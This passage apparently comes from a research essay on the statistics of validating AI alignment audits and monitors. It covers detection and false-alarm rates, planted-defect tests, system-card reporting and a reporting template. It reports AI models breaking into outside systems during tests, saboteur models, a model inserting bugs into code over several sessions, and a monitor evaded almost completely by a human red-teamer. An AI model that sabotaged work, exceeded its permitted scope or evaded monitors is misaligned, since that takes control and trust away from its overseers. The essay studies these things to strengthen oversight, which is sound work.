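| 1% | 42% | 0.27% |
| 5% | 13% | 0.29% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.34% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 0.54% |

The false-alarm rate largely determines how much evidence a flag provides, but the developer's claim omits it. Measuring it well also requires many clean models. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a tester would need to test 59 clean models without a single false alarm.

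Real misbehaviour can be much rarer than 1 in 100. After its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. Millions of false leads did no harm here, because a second stage could check them with little effort. But finding all four known incidents is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 47%, so the search could have missed others.

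### What a silent audit is worth

When an audit finds nothing, the odds that the model is defective change by

$$\frac{1-\text{detection rate}}{1-\text{false-alarm rate}} = \frac{0.27}{0.95} \approx 0.28.$$

The audit therefore divides the odds of a defect by about 3.5. If a model started with a 1% chance of a defect, it now has about a 0.3% chance. If it started at 50%, perhaps because an earlier version had the same problem, it still has a 22% chance.

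The result depends heavily on the detection rate, and 14 behaviours are too few to estimate it well. If the rate is 50%, the low end of the rough interval, the absence of a flag divides the odds of a defect by only 1.9, compared with 24 if the rate is 96%. If the tool finds some type of defect no more often than it flags clean models, the absence of a flag is no evidence that a model lacks that type of defect.

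Anthropic, for example, acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in its four incidents. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that contained mixed signs of being real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It has since added such tests. Citing the incidents, it also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

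When an audit finds no problem, the auditor can test whether it would have caught one by planting a known problem and repeating the audit. *CleanScore* (2026) does this for audits that look for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. After ten comparisons found nothing, the researchers estimated what those results could not rule out. They also trained models on 100 of the audited questions, left out another 100 as a control, and ran the same audit again. Someone auditing a language model for defects could likewise plant one in a copy of a model that has just passed. If the audit misses the planted defect, the original pass means little for defects of that kind. Even if the audit finds it, the audit may have picked up traces of the planting rather than the defect itself.

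### How developers report the validation of their tools

A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. In the summary of its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model's audit results for overall misaligned behaviour were slightly worse than Opus 5's and better than Mythos 5's. Such a comparison can show whether a model is better or worse than earlier ones, but not how many defects the audit misses in all of them.

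Even the direction of a difference between models can mislead if developers built the audit around particular models. In a write-up of another set of audits, Anthropic warns that its scenarios often contain details tailored to the models it used while refining them. A different model may fail less often only because nobody has found the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), developers ran 320 audits of each model, 20 in each of 16 scenarios where the model could unnecessarily weaken a control over itself. They excluded audits in which, according to a language-model judge, the model noticed the test, the setup was invalid, the model never reached the decision, or there was too little evidence of what happened. The published rate for each model is the share of the remaining audits with a clear violation or an attempt at one.

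Dropping invalid audits is sensible, but readers need to know how many were dropped, because six violations are 1.9% of 320 audits but 5% of 120. If a model often recognises tests, fewer valid audits remain, and its behaviour in them may not be typical. The violation rate measures only how often the model misbehaves in these scenarios. To measure how often the audit would catch a model that misbehaves elsewhere, the developers would have to run the audit on models with known defects.

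Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test, the saboteur game described earlier. They ran it after *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had cited Anthropic's audits as evidence that its models were unlikely to sabotage the company. The test improves on AuditBench by including two harmless models. But finding all three saboteurs supports only a detection rate above 37%, and clearing both harmless models is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

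The result also depended on which harmless models the saboteurs were compared with. Treutlein and colleagues used fine-tuned models that misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones. If they had used the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead, the automated scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs rather than one, and they could have reported that the agent needed no human help.

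Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview contains more of what a reviewer needs. It reports four exercises with deliberately misaligned models, including a failure in the latest one. That model put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this, although Anthropic's separate monitoring caught it. Anthropic treats the miss as consistent with its view that audits can overlook rare behaviour. This is fair, provided that nobody then cites a clean audit as evidence that rare behaviour is absent.

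Anthropic describes all the earlier exercises as successes. A footnote gives the results for individual models and shows that the automated audit missed three of ten planted quirks. The success rate is three out of four by exercise and 15 out of 19 by model. Neither figure is a good detection rate, because the exercises used different methods and only one involved a serious effort to make the defect hard to find. The footnote also mentions four comparison models that were supposed to be sound. A brief review found concerning behaviour in all four, though less than in the misaligned models. Whether those count as false alarms depends on how much bad behaviour the auditor requires before flagging a model, so a developer should set that threshold in advance.

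The update gives the most information about the monitors that watch Claude's work inside Anthropic. One monitor flagged 96% of a set of stealthy sabotage attempts and 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. At those rates, if 1 conversation in 100,000 were sabotage, about 1 flag in 1,250 would point to real sabotage, which explains why Anthropic filters the flags again before people review them.

A staff member of METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking a second monitor. The monitor caught 92% of artificial examples of dangerous behaviour, and all of them after an upgrade. It caught about 0% of attacks that used the best human strategy, both before and after the upgrade. Publishing only the results on artificial examples would have been accurate but very misleading.

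Even well-reported tests can be criticized for how they were chosen. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that eight ways in which a model could cause a catastrophe are each unlikely or under control. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a list is strong evidence only if it works like a held-out test set. If the company designed its safeguards with those eight in mind, success on them is little evidence that the safeguards would handle a ninth. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble, because it overlooked about 141,000 test runs with unintended internet access until problems at OpenAI prompted it to look. His objection to the list applies to any safety argument whose list of threats also guided the design of the safeguards, though it doesn't show that the risk is high.

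### A reporting template

*Audit Cards* (2025) offers a general checklist for describing how an evaluation was done, drawn from 28 earlier works. A claim about an auditing tool needs a shorter and more specific record. Here it is for the invented tool, with invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Log of variants | 31 versions, all tuned on six behaviours; results for each version attached |
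| Development score | 89% on those six behaviours |
| Held-out score | 61% on eight other behaviours, run once; 95% interval about 27% to 95% |
| Baselines on the same eight | Chat alone 34%; perplexity differencing 65% |
| Results by type | Pleases the user 70%; slants its advice 75%; spoils its work 43% |
| Results by recipe | Documents 84%; transcripts 38% |
| False alarms | When free to report nothing, the agent found 44% of the held-out defects and accused 3 of 14 clean fine-tuned models |
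| Adaptive result | Two engineers with the tool's code spent 100 hours each; the tool then found 2 of 10 new defects |

The last entry is the exact claim these results support: "We tested the tool on eight behaviours that we had not tuned it on, planted in Llama 3.3 70B by fine-tuning. An agent using the tool found 61% of them when allowed ten guesses. This is better than chat alone but no better than perplexity differencing. The tool often misses defects learned from transcripts and defects designed to evade it."
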